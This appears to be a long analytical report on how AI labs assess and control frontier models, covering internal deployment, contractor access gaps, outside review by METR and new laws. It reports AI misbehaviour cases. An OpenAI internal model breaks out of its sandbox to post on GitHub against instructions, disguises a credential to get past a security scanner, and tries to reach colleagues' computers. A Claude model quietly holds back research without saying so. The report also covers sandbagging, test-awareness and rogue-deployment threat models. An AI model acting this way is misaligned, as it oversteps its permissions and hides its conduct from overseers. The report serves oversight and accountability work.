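Catastrophic behaviour is harder to test for, because an ordinary conversation seldom gives a model the chance to sabotage safety research or steal its own weights. A lab usually has to construct such a chance, and the model may detect that the situation is artificial. Simulating employees' coding sessions helps, because they involve real access to the lab's systems, but most of these sessions are still routine.

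Anthropic argues that its alignment assessment is reliable despite this problem because the company has tested its methods for finding misalignment. It also examines the model's internals for signs that the model's behaviour does not match its reasoning. But it warns that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI plans either to find a way to measure the model's true performance or to assume a cautious upper limit. For example, if a model solves 40% of a set of hacking problems but might be holding back, the lab could choose safeguards for a model that solves 80%. Assuming a limit is safe if the limit is high enough, but the lab may restrict a harmless model.

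### Tests that have become too easy

An evaluation is saturated when the best models score so well that it can no longer measure their progress. If two models both solve every problem, the test cannot show whether one is much more dangerous than the other. It also cannot support the simplest kind of safety case, which is that the model lacks the ability to cause serious harm.

A story carried by Webull reports that Anthropic's most concrete tests for automated research have begun to saturate, which is why the company is less confident in the "low" rating. It now has to give more weight to broader judgements, such as whether a model could replace its researchers and whether overall progress is accelerating. Anthropic believes Fable 5.1 remains well below its human researchers and has not pushed progress above the current trend.

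A measure of overall progress cannot saturate in the same way, but it may give a late warning. By the time a lab can clearly see that progress has doubled in speed, AI may have been accelerating its research for months. Harder tests would give earlier warning, but they are expensive to make and may soon saturate too.

### Evidence produced by AI

Labs increasingly use AI to examine evidence about AI models. Anthropic first used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the internet, but the search missed a relevant set. The company discovered the omission while preparing transcripts for METR. It then searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. A person reading one a minute would need about 77 years of full-time work to review them all.

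The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is a useful check, but all four came from tests built by one partner and involved the same kind of mistaken internet connection. The search may still miss other kinds of misbehaviour, especially those that do not involve the internet. Deployment Simulation could also miss bad behaviour if the model's written reasoning becomes less informative, because the graders partly rely on it.

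The August Risk Report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Claude may well notice errors that tired employees miss, but readers cannot treat its review as an independent opinion.

Anthropic recommends much stricter standards once AI does most of the research behind risk assessments. Developers would then have to consider carefully whether AI systems had manipulated much of the key evidence. A lab can prepare by checking a sample of the transcripts its AI has cleared and by repeating important searches with a model from another company.

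## Limiting use inside the company

To check its August Risk Report, Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal chat channels, documents and code. The model finished its review in 24 minutes, according to The Next Web. This was a deployment even though no customer took part, because the model worked with real company information and could influence what the company published about its own safety. A lab has to decide how far to trust a model with such work long before it decides whether to sell the model.

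### Why internal use carries its own risks

A faulty model used inside an AI lab can damage the lab's next model. Claude writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic adds to its production systems. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April assessment of Mythos Preview, reported that staff were using the model for research, model training, security work and the safeguards on released models, sometimes with little human involvement. If such a model put a flaw into the training code, the flaw could affect its successor. If the model had also helped write the successor's tests, those tests might miss the effects.

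Safety research can go wrong in a similar way. Anthropic once asked Claude to look for new kinds of training data that make a model misaligned, so that researchers could study them. Claude improved known methods but would not invent new ones, and staff found out three days later, when someone read its notebook. *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Substack commentary, describes Claude's reluctance as partly understandable, since such methods could be dangerous, but argues that a model should refuse openly. Until someone read the notebook, researchers could have concluded from the lack of new methods that there were few to find.

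Staff cannot read everything that models produce for them. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August AI agents were working six hours in interactive sessions for every hour an employee worked. Even a non-technical employee would need half the working week to read all their agents' output.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* considered whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, a group of agents that keeps running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to detect and shut down. METR expected that limit to weaken substantially within months, and models have improved a good deal since then.

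### What a lab has to decide

A lab first has to decide whether the model is ready for any internal use. Anthropic reviews its models before staff start using them, but this review is much shorter than the one before release and consists mostly of discussions among the people responsible. Most or all of the evidence comes from earlier saved versions of the model. The Substack commentary suggests that the main review arguably belongs here, because internal use may be the most dangerous stage. That seems right for a lab with a lead, which can wait a few extra weeks more easily than a lab trying to catch up.

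The lab then has to choose **which staff** may use the model. It can start with one or two teams whose computers are already well monitored. Anthropic did something like this with Model 2, first allowing limited use in places with better controls. The first users should include people who can recognise misbehaviour, since an engineer with a deadline may welcome a shortcut the model takes and not report it.

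Which tasks to allow depends on how easily people can check and undo the work. Anthropic says in its April assessment that serious sabotage is very unlikely if models cannot reliably do complex technical work and people review their output, but that the risk is higher if models routinely do the work of senior technical employees with very little oversight. A lab can therefore let a new model fix bugs in an internal website well before it lets the model edit the training code or design safety tests.

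The lab also has to limit **which systems and credentials** the model can use. Mythos Preview had no permission to manage access controls, which included granting new permissions to itself or anyone else. This rule is sensible, but Anthropic acknowledged that the model still had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the company was worried about, and that restricted access alone could not rule out any of the routes to catastrophe the company had considered.

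The August Risk Report describes an accident that began when an Anthropic employee, whose use of AI nobody was monitoring, gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The task involved starting more agents, and outdated instructions caused the new agents to run without permission checks or monitoring. Staff noticed only because the agent deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident. A lab can prevent this particular failure by making the limits and monitoring on any new agent at least as strict as those on the agent that started it. When Anthropic published the report, it was still extending its monitoring, which did not yet cover all employees or all use of its most sensitive computers.

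**Human approval** works only if people have time to think about each request. If an employee runs six agents and each asks for permission 20 times an hour, the employee gets a request every 30 seconds and will soon approve them without reading. The lab should require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse or that weaken its defences, such as deleting data, changing permissions, sending anything outside the company, or editing the code that trains and monitors models. Automated checks have to handle most of the rest. Anthropic already uses Opus 4.8 to review proposed changes to its code.

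Finally, the lab should write down **what triggers withdrawal** of the model from internal use and who can order it. An attempt by the model to get around a barrier or conceal an action is a reasonable trigger, even if it does no damage. Withdrawal becomes harder as more teams build their work around the model, so the lab should keep the previous model available. If withdrawal would stop work altogether, managers will be tempted to dismiss the warning.

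### OpenAI's long-running model

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI had designed the model to work by itself for very long periods. It then allowed limited internal use under monitoring, and saw behaviour that its tests had not revealed.

Earlier models that ran into a restriction would stop and return to the user, but this one often kept trying. In one internal evaluation, OpenAI had the model attempt the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, the chat service, but under the contest's rules, entrants publish on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. To follow the contest's rules,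 the model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and published its entry on GitHub.

OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. One of the six came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which an outside company was testing on the contest. So an idea from an unreleased OpenAI model helped a competitor's model set a record, even though nobody stole anything.

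In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the problem it was working on. A security scanner blocked it, so the model disguised its credential to get past the scanner. It described this openly in its comments to the user and in its written reasoning. Many controls judge one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user about sensitive ones. They can miss a plan like this because each step may look acceptable by itself.

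After incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal access and turned the failures into new tests. It reports that models which did better on those tests also behaved more safely in real use. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as a session went on, so it trained the model to remember them for longer. It added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it if the model seems to be getting around a restriction. The user then reviews what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI gave users a better view of what the model had done to make this review easier.

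OpenAI then replayed a small set of past cases with the new safeguards, which missed only misbehaviour that the company judged to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model tried for no good reason to access other employees' computers. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop. Both attempts failed. If OpenAI based its severity ratings partly on the damage done, they are less reassuring, because a more capable model might succeed.

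After the replay, OpenAI restored limited access. When it published its account on July 20, it knew of no serious attempt to get around the safeguards in the previous several weeks. The company had deliberately made the first version cautious and was adjusting the safeguards to interrupt people less often.

### How much the case proves

OpenAI had little reason to invent embarrassing failures, so its account is good evidence that a model can pass a leading lab's tests and still misbehave in real work. The account also shows that a lab can withdraw a model from its own staff, which is easier when few of them depend on it.

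The account is weaker evidence that the repairs worked. OpenAI does not give the number of users or sessions, or the rate of misbehaviour before and after the changes. It changed the model, the monitoring and the tools for users at about the same time, so outsiders cannot tell which change helped most. The model did not always repeat its earlier misbehaviour in the replayed sessions, so the comparison is rough. The model may also have misbehaved more than it seemed to in the weeks after OpenAI restored access, because the company could count only what its monitors and users noticed.

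The new monitor also leaves the user to decide whether to restart the agent after an alarm. An engineer whose agent has been working for two days may badly want the task finished, and so has a reason to conclude that the alarm is false. A lab could reduce this problem by requiring someone outside the project to approve the restart whenever the alarm concerns a security barrier.

The day OpenAI published this account, its staff linked the break-in at Hugging Face to the company's own hacking tests. OpenAI had handled one internal deployment fairly carefully while agents elsewhere in the company were breaking into other people's systems. Outsiders therefore can't infer much about the rest of a lab from one good example of internal control.

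### Model 2

OpenAI restored access to its model for a limited group. Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily, although customers have no access to it. Anthropic says Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and noticeably better at many internal tasks, but that the improvement is smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

Model 2 scores about 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general capability index, with wide margins of error. The Substack commentary equates this with roughly a month of progress. The difference is larger on a test of past problems from Anthropic's own work, where Model 2 found the underlying cause in 62.8% of cases and Mythos 5 in 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Model 2 therefore seems to have improved most at the kind of work that would help Anthropic build later models.

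As of August 2026, Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2. The company told Axios that it routinely trains and tests exploratory models it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of them. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that staff use the model for coding, agentic tasks and generating data. The Substack commentary suggests that Model 2 may be too specialized to make a good product, that Anthropic may consider it too dangerous to release, or that the company may worry a release would speed up its competitors.

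Model 2 has not gone through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a release. Some omissions would be reasonable, since a lab has less need to know how a model responds to millions of anonymous customers if only its staff will use it. But tests for misalignment are at least as important for an internal model, because it can reach systems that customers never see. Anthropic included Model 2 in its August misalignment assessment, alongside Mythos 5.

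A model used only inside the company can still affect customers. If it generates training data for a later product, any undesirable behavior in that data may carry over to the product. The lab should record which model produced which training data, so that it can find and remove the data if it later discovers a fault.

### Who counts as an insider

Rules for internal use depend on knowing who has internal access, and Anthropic lost track of this in 2025. Like other labs, it pays contractors to talk to its models and judge the answers to help train them. About 50,000 people had access through its feedback platforms. Outside vendors handled the vetting, and many had no screening that could have stopped even someone who wanted help making a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic now thinks such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for example testing the models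 for weaknesses.

For eleven months, Anthropic's systems treated 50,000 people whom the company had never vetted as internal users because their traffic carried a software flag meant only for internal use. The flag stopped the filters against biological weapons from running on their 133 million exchanges. It also turned off the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges for review.

After discovering the gap in April 2026, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 examine everything that people had typed during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

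- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, which used the same platforms;
- 378 came from exercises in which contractors deliberately tried to provoke bad answers;
- 62 had neither explanation.

Staff read all 62 and a random selection of 30 of the deliberate exercises. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clear misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger to the public. The search supports that view, though it relied on one model to choose what people read. The search also came too late to stop anyone, since a person who got dangerous instructions in June 2025 would have had them for most of a year.

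Anthropic learned of another failure on the same platforms that month, when someone outside the company reported that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. The contractors used the key for purposes outside their assigned work. They could reach Mythos Preview, among other models. Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview from general release at the time, and it was running without the filters that block biological-weapons requests.

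Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors did not obtain model weights or customer data, or get into the company's core networks. But the route had been open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was available for about two of them. Anthropic's response was excellent, but because it learned of the problem from a tip, the response time is almost no evidence of how quickly it would have noticed on its own.

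A lab can avoid some of this trouble by no longer treating "internal" users as a single category. Engineers, contractors, vendors and outside testers need different permissions, and the software should treat each of them as an ordinary customer until someone approves an exception. Each exception should have a named owner and an expiry date. If researchers need to turn off a filter, the logging should stay on. If Anthropic's flag had expired after three months, someone would have had to look at it in August 2025 instead of finding it the following April.

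### The objection to secret capability

Even if a lab controls internal use perfectly, it may be wrong to keep a powerful model to itself for long, because the public cannot prepare for abilities it doesn't know about. Anthropic's Risk Reports can be six months apart, and each describes the situation as of a date up to a month before publication. If staff started using a new model just after that date, the public might not learn of it for about seven months, unless the company chose or was legally required to announce it sooner.

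A private model also gives power to whoever controls it. In its August report, Anthropic worries that an authoritarian regime with a growing lead in AI could gain lasting advantages in war and surveillance. A company's leaders could gain similar advantages on a smaller scale. *Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the precautions Anthropic plans to complete before models can automate research, such as stronger security and fuller logs, do not address concentration of power. Internal access rules do not help much either, because the leaders who might abuse the model also approve the rules.

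Using the model internally may also increase the lab's lead. Anthropic believes that AI has made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. METR, which saw non-public data, had doubts about the early-warning threshold but agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. For example, a lab might be six months ahead and have an internal model that lets it work one and a half times as fast as its rivals. If it keeps the model to itself for six months, it does nine months' work while they do six, and its lead grows to nine months. An analyst who posts as ChrisGPT told Axios in August that if Anthropic kept going internally while others slowed down, it would most likely be the first to reach artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of work.

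Releasing the model would not necessarily be better, because it would give the same abilities to criminals and careless developers and let competitors train their own models on its answers. Anthropic accepts that its released models already speed up AI development elsewhere, partly because they show investors and rivals what is possible.

Limited internal use also catches some problems while they are small. Suppose a fault appears once in 2,000 sessions. If 50 employees each run ten sessions a day, they will encounter it about once every four days, and the lab can investigate each case. With 5,000 users, it will appear about 25 times on the first day. OpenAI, for example, saw the failures of its long-running model while it could still easily pause access. Like tests, a small trial will still miss very rare faults.

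This argument supports a small trial with a clear purpose, but not months of heavy use across a whole company, which exposes the lab to many more failures and mostly serves to get more work done. A lab that continues such use should have to justify it as it would a release, with full tests for misalignment and a new decision each time the model gets more users or more access.

The objection to secrecy is also easier to answer than the objection to delay, because a lab can disclose a model without releasing it. It can say that the model exists, roughly what it can do, how many people use it and whether staff are using it to build its successor. This would give little help to a thief or a terrorist, though it might encourage rivals to hurry. Anthropic disclosed most of these facts about Model 2, but only after its staff were already using the model heavily. An announcement at the start of internal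 use would have given outsiders a chance to ask questions before the company depended on the model.

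## Review by outsiders and duties to governments

Once a lab announces a model, outsiders can ask questions about it, but they cannot check the answers without external review, in which people outside the lab examine its models, evidence or procedures. Labs have mostly arranged such reviews voluntarily. New laws in California, New York and the European Union add some reporting duties.

### Four kinds of review

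Outsiders can test the model, examine the lab's argument that the risk is acceptable, audit its security, or check whether it followed its own procedures.

| Kind of review | Access the reviewer needs | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | The model, ideally with its refusals switched off and its full reasoning visible | What the model can do, and some of the ways it misbehaves | Whether the lab's safeguards work in daily use |
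| Examining the risk argument | The unredacted argument, the evidence behind it, and staff who can answer questions | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Whether the lab left out or misreported evidence |
| Auditing security | Buildings, networks, logs, and permission to attempt a break-in | Whether particular defences exist and withstand particular attacks | Whether a more capable attacker could still get in |
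| Checking procedure | Records of decisions, tests and dates | Whether the lab did what it promised | Whether the promises were good enough |

Passing one kind of review is weak evidence that a lab would pass the others. For eleven months, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations. Someone testing the public model would have found the filters working, and someone examining the risk argument would probably have accepted that they were in place. A reviewer needed the traffic records, and a reason to look at them, to find the gap.

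Labs also commit to some kinds of outside review more firmly than others. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties, lists security audits and attempted break-ins among its regular checks. But it states only that the company "may" ask independent experts to test a model or advise on whether its safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic promises that a third party will check about once a year whether the company kept the main procedural commitments in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The check does not cover whether the resulting decisions were sound.

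### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The best public record of outsiders examining a lab's risk argument comes from METR, which evaluates frontier models. Three of its reviews of Anthropic's documents show what an outside reviewer can find and how much the review depends on the lab's cooperation.

| Anthropic's document | Period of METR's work | Non-public material | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
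| Pilot sabotage report | August 20 to October 28, 2025 | Unredacted report, internal critique, test data, answers to a checklist, one staff interview | Agreed that the risk was very low |
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | February 11 to March 4, 2026 | Five redacted passages, internal critique, answers to more than two dozen questions | Agreed, with two major objections |
| Automated-research section of the February 2026 Risk Report | March 6 to April 27, 2026 | Survey questions, monitoring results, internal critique | Agreed, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate |

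Anthropic (2025) sought the review of its pilot report as a trial of "a potential future accountability process". METR read the company's documents and sent it an assurance checklist of the assumptions METR's judgement would depend on, asking Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. For example, METR asked whether anyone had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability, and whether training had penalized the model for writing about deception.

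The checklist produced the most useful result of the review. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that this might not have been true, and revised parts of its report. Such pressure can make written reasoning less honest, so the answer affected how much anyone could trust Anthropic's monitoring.

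METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists three remaining significant disagreements. METR thought that Opus 4 might hide misaligned goals without reasoning about them in writing, and that it might recognize tests more easily than Anthropic claimed. METR also asked how Anthropic had decided that sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data would be complicated for a model. An earlier draft had six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version had three and nine.

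METR tried to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but METR managed only one interview, in which it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview may reveal an honest mistake, but it offers very little protection against a company that wants to mislead its reviewer.

**Opus 4.6.** The next review was much faster. METR received Anthropic's draft on February 11, 2026, returned a draft review two weeks later and finished three weeks after starting. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe enabled by the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. However, it was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests.

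METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives two main reasons for doubt. First, Anthropic relied heavily on artificial test situations without studying in depth how often the model recognized that they were artificial. Second, METR knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. While measuring the abilities of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did, though it had not checked both models in the same way.

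The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none of them believed Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three had originally thought this likely and two had thought it already possible, but Anthropic counted all five as negative after contacting them.

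Anthropic revised its report, and METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. Anthropic also told METR privately that its experiments on covert sabotage had some methodological problems, which readers of the published report could not have found, and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at sabotage than the results suggested. METR became slightly less worried about the model's skill at sabotage but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

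METR then examined Anthropic's argument, based on the same survey, that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. This time METR saw the questions. The most reassuring answer employees could choose on the most important question was that success within three months was unlikely, meaning a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

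METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists further problems with the survey. Employees could see from its title and opening that Anthropic would use it to decide whether a higher safety level applied. A heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged low estimates. Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

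One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review. One covered the section as it stood, and the other assumed Anthropic would correct its handling of the missing answer and make another minor change. Both included the larger criticism that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, for instance by running every experiment while people chose the direction.

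METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original Risk Report. It agreed because of its own tests, and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports that the model was automating a dangerous field of research.

A lab that holds back its model has no record of public use to show a reviewer, so it has to provide much better evidence from its own tests and from internal use. In all three cases, customers already had the models when METR reviewed them. Anthropic improved its documents as a result, but the reviews came too late to affect the decision to release.

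### Anthropic's rules for outside review

Anthropic's policy of July 2026 sets out when the company must get a review. It has to complete a full one only if a Risk Report meets both of these conditions:

- The report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past its threshold for automated research.
- The public version is "significantly redacted", meaning that it leaves out so much important information that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether the conclusions are right.

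The responsible scaling officer (who oversees the policy), the chief executive, the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report meets the second condition. The trust is separate from management and helps choose the company's directors.

By July 2026, Anthropic had concluded that none of its models had crossed the threshold, so its rules did not yet require any review, even of a heavily redacted report. METR's reviews were voluntary on Anthropic's part. The rules would not require review of a complete report even if the model were far above the threshold.

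A rule that applied to every report on a model past the threshold would be safer than one that exempted complete reports. The exemption makes some sense, because outsiders can examine the argument in a complete report themselves, but even a complete report usually summarizes its evidence. METR learned from private material about the worst faults in Anthropic's survey, which were in the wording of the questions and the follow-up conversations. Covering every report would require little more of Anthropic than it has already done voluntarily.

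The trust can fill some of this gap. In April 2026, Anthropic gave it the power to request a review of all or part of any Risk Report, even if neither condition applies. The review may be public or private. Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting its board, and the trust must approve them.

Reviewers need experience testing AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and they need to understand how such tests can mislead. The reviewing organization, the people doing the review and everyone above them in the organization must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also cannot be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at Anthropic.

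Anthropic also wants reviewers who have reason to be candid. For example, it would exclude teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on working with Anthropic and similar companies. That wording is rather weak, since a firm that earned 80% of its income from AI labs would not depend on them entirely but would still be reluctant to offend them.

The process runs in this order:

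1. Anthropic's experts draft the Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues.
2. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer approve it and decide what it means for development and deployment.
3. They send it to the board and the trust.
4. Within a week of that, Anthropic shares it with at least one outside reviewer.
5. It asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving the report.

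Management therefore makes its decision before the reviewer starts. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board and the trust consider the report, and may require this later.

Thirty days is also short, judging by METR's experience. The Opus 4.6 review was published 29 days after METR received the draft, based on the date in METR (2026). The pilot took about ten weeks, and the review of the automated-research section, only part of a Risk Report, took nine weeks to be made public.

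Anthropic may remove material from the public version to obey the law or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy, but it must disclose that each redaction exists. Reviewers see nearly everything, because the company can withhold only what the law forbids it to share or it must withhold to keep its legal rights. They comment on whether the public redactions are reasonable and whether the hidden material affects any of their disagreements. METR had already done this in its earlier reviews. It found all five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report justified, though it thought Anthropic could publish some of the information in one passage with little downside.

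Since July, Anthropic has also been free to divide a report among several reviewers, as long as every section is seen by at least one. An expert on biological weapons can then review the section on weapons, which METR does not feel qualified to judge. But the sections depend on each other. For example, the case against misalignment relies on the company's monitoring and security. If each reviewer assumes that someone else has checked those, nobody outside the company may have examined the whole argument.

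### Testing by governments

Governments have specialists in weapons and hacking, and secret information about both, which private reviewers usually lack. Britain and the United States have each used this expertise to test models before release, with the labs' agreement.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the government's technology department. The government set it up without statutory power to demand a model or delay its release, so it depends on labs for access. In November 2024, AISI and its American counterpart published the results of a joint test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they conducted before Anthropic released the model. They published the results of a similar test of OpenAI's o1 the next month.

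Such tests can reveal ordinary faults as well as dangerous abilities. AISI found that earlier Claude models often refused to help with AI safety research, and Anthropic reported a significant improvement in Opus 4.6. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, reports that AISI published technical guidance in October 2026 on gaps that appear while labs train and evaluate frontier models.

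On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, 2026). Models that score above a secret threshold become "covered frontier models". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before the model's first release to trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

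Developers can refuse to submit their models for review. The final order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, although some officials had compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new medicines in the US, Tech Policy Press reported. By June 24, OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models for review while the White House pressed Meta to join, according to *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026).

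The administration finished the details of its voluntary AI safety tests on schedule in early August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. A White House official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The testing framework was still secret in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

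Secrecy is reasonable for the test questions, since a developer could train a model on them and an attacker could learn from them. Secrecy about the procedure is harder to justify, because it keeps outsiders from knowing how a government review ends, what a bad result leads to, or whether the reviewers treat every company alike. The tests concern hacking, so a good result gives little reassurance about biological weapons or sabotage inside the lab.

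### What the laws require

California, New York and the EU require some disclosures. GovAI notes that their rules build on safety frameworks that companies had already written. None of these rules requires a lab to get government permission before releasing a model.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Voluntary way to comply with the binding AI Act |
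| Before or at release | Publish a report on the model and its risks | Largely follows California | Send the EU's AI Office a report on the model and its risks |
| Internal use | Send the state summaries of risk assessments | Largely follows California | Assess risks during development, mainly for models bound for the EU market |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
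| Outside review | Disclose how far third parties took part | Largely follows California | Use outside evaluators, with exceptions |

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When these developers release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessment and of any role outside evaluators played.

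The law also covers models that a company uses only internally. The company's framework must address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The company must send summaries of its assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. The public may not see these summaries.

SB 53 is weaker on incidents. Theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a lab could lose its most capable model and have no duty under this rule to report it. A model deceiving its developer to escape control counts if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Lawyers could dispute whether the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a hacking test, would qualify. The state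 can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a leading AI lab.

New York's legislature passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed that ban and brought the act much closer to California's law. The amended act gives companies less time to report incidents than California's law does, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

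The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning severe risks that could spread widely. Under the act's timetable, the European Commission could begin enforcing these rules on August 2, 2026. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta declined, but companies that do not sign must still obey the act.

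The code requires more evidence than the American laws do. A signatory must normally send the AI Office a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable by the time it puts the model on the EU market. It must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone suitable. Signatories must report a serious security breach, including theft of the weights, within five days.

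OpenAI has to update its EU report if something seriously undermines the argument that a model is safe, such as further training that changes the model's abilities. Every six months, it will consider whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, but it will skip the update if, for example, it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

The EU rules are probably weaker on secret models, because the AI Act mainly covers models that companies place on the market. A model that a lab keeps entirely for its own research may fall largely outside it. OpenAI applies its legal framework to models it has released and "in some cases internally", for the risk that a model evades oversight. California's rule on internal use better fits an internal model like Anthropic's Model 2, if the model passes the computing threshold. That threshold is a crude measure, because better training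 methods can produce a dangerous model with less computing.

The American laws may also change. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported that in June 2026 members of both parties in Congress circulated a draft that would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws. California still has to decide how to put its own law into practice, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that its choices will affect AI governance well beyond the state. One important choice is what quality of summary to accept from labs, because a lab could meet the three-month schedule with vague summaries from which the state would learn very little.

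### The limits of review, and some remedies

An outside reviewer can tell a lab that its safety argument is poor, but usually cannot stop the release. METR and the British and American testers have no power to do so. The law or a company's own board can provide a way to block a release, but the reviewer has to rely on someone else to use it.

Anthropic recommends that outside bodies have the power to judge safety cases. Until they do, a lab could promise to release a model only after the outside reviewer has published its review, and to answer every significant objection in writing. The lab could still disagree with the reviewer, but staff, customers and officials would know about the disagreement before the release.

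Reviewers also depend on the lab for access, and a lab that dislikes a review can choose someone else next time. In both of METR's 2026 reviews described above, Anthropic had the right to veto publication. It did not do so, and the only change it required was that METR reword one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic trained the model. But a reviewer who knows that the company can suppress the whole document has a reason to soften it. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove secrets and nothing else. Anthropic's current rules mostly meet this standard, since they require reviewers to protect confidential information but otherwise let them publish what they like, including complaints about the company's conduct.

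METR also got better terms for its assessment of internal AI use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of them had the right to approve the published report. This probably makes it easier for METR to be blunt, and a reviewer that works with four labs depends less on any one of them. METR nevertheless warned that the project was not designed to provide robust accountability.

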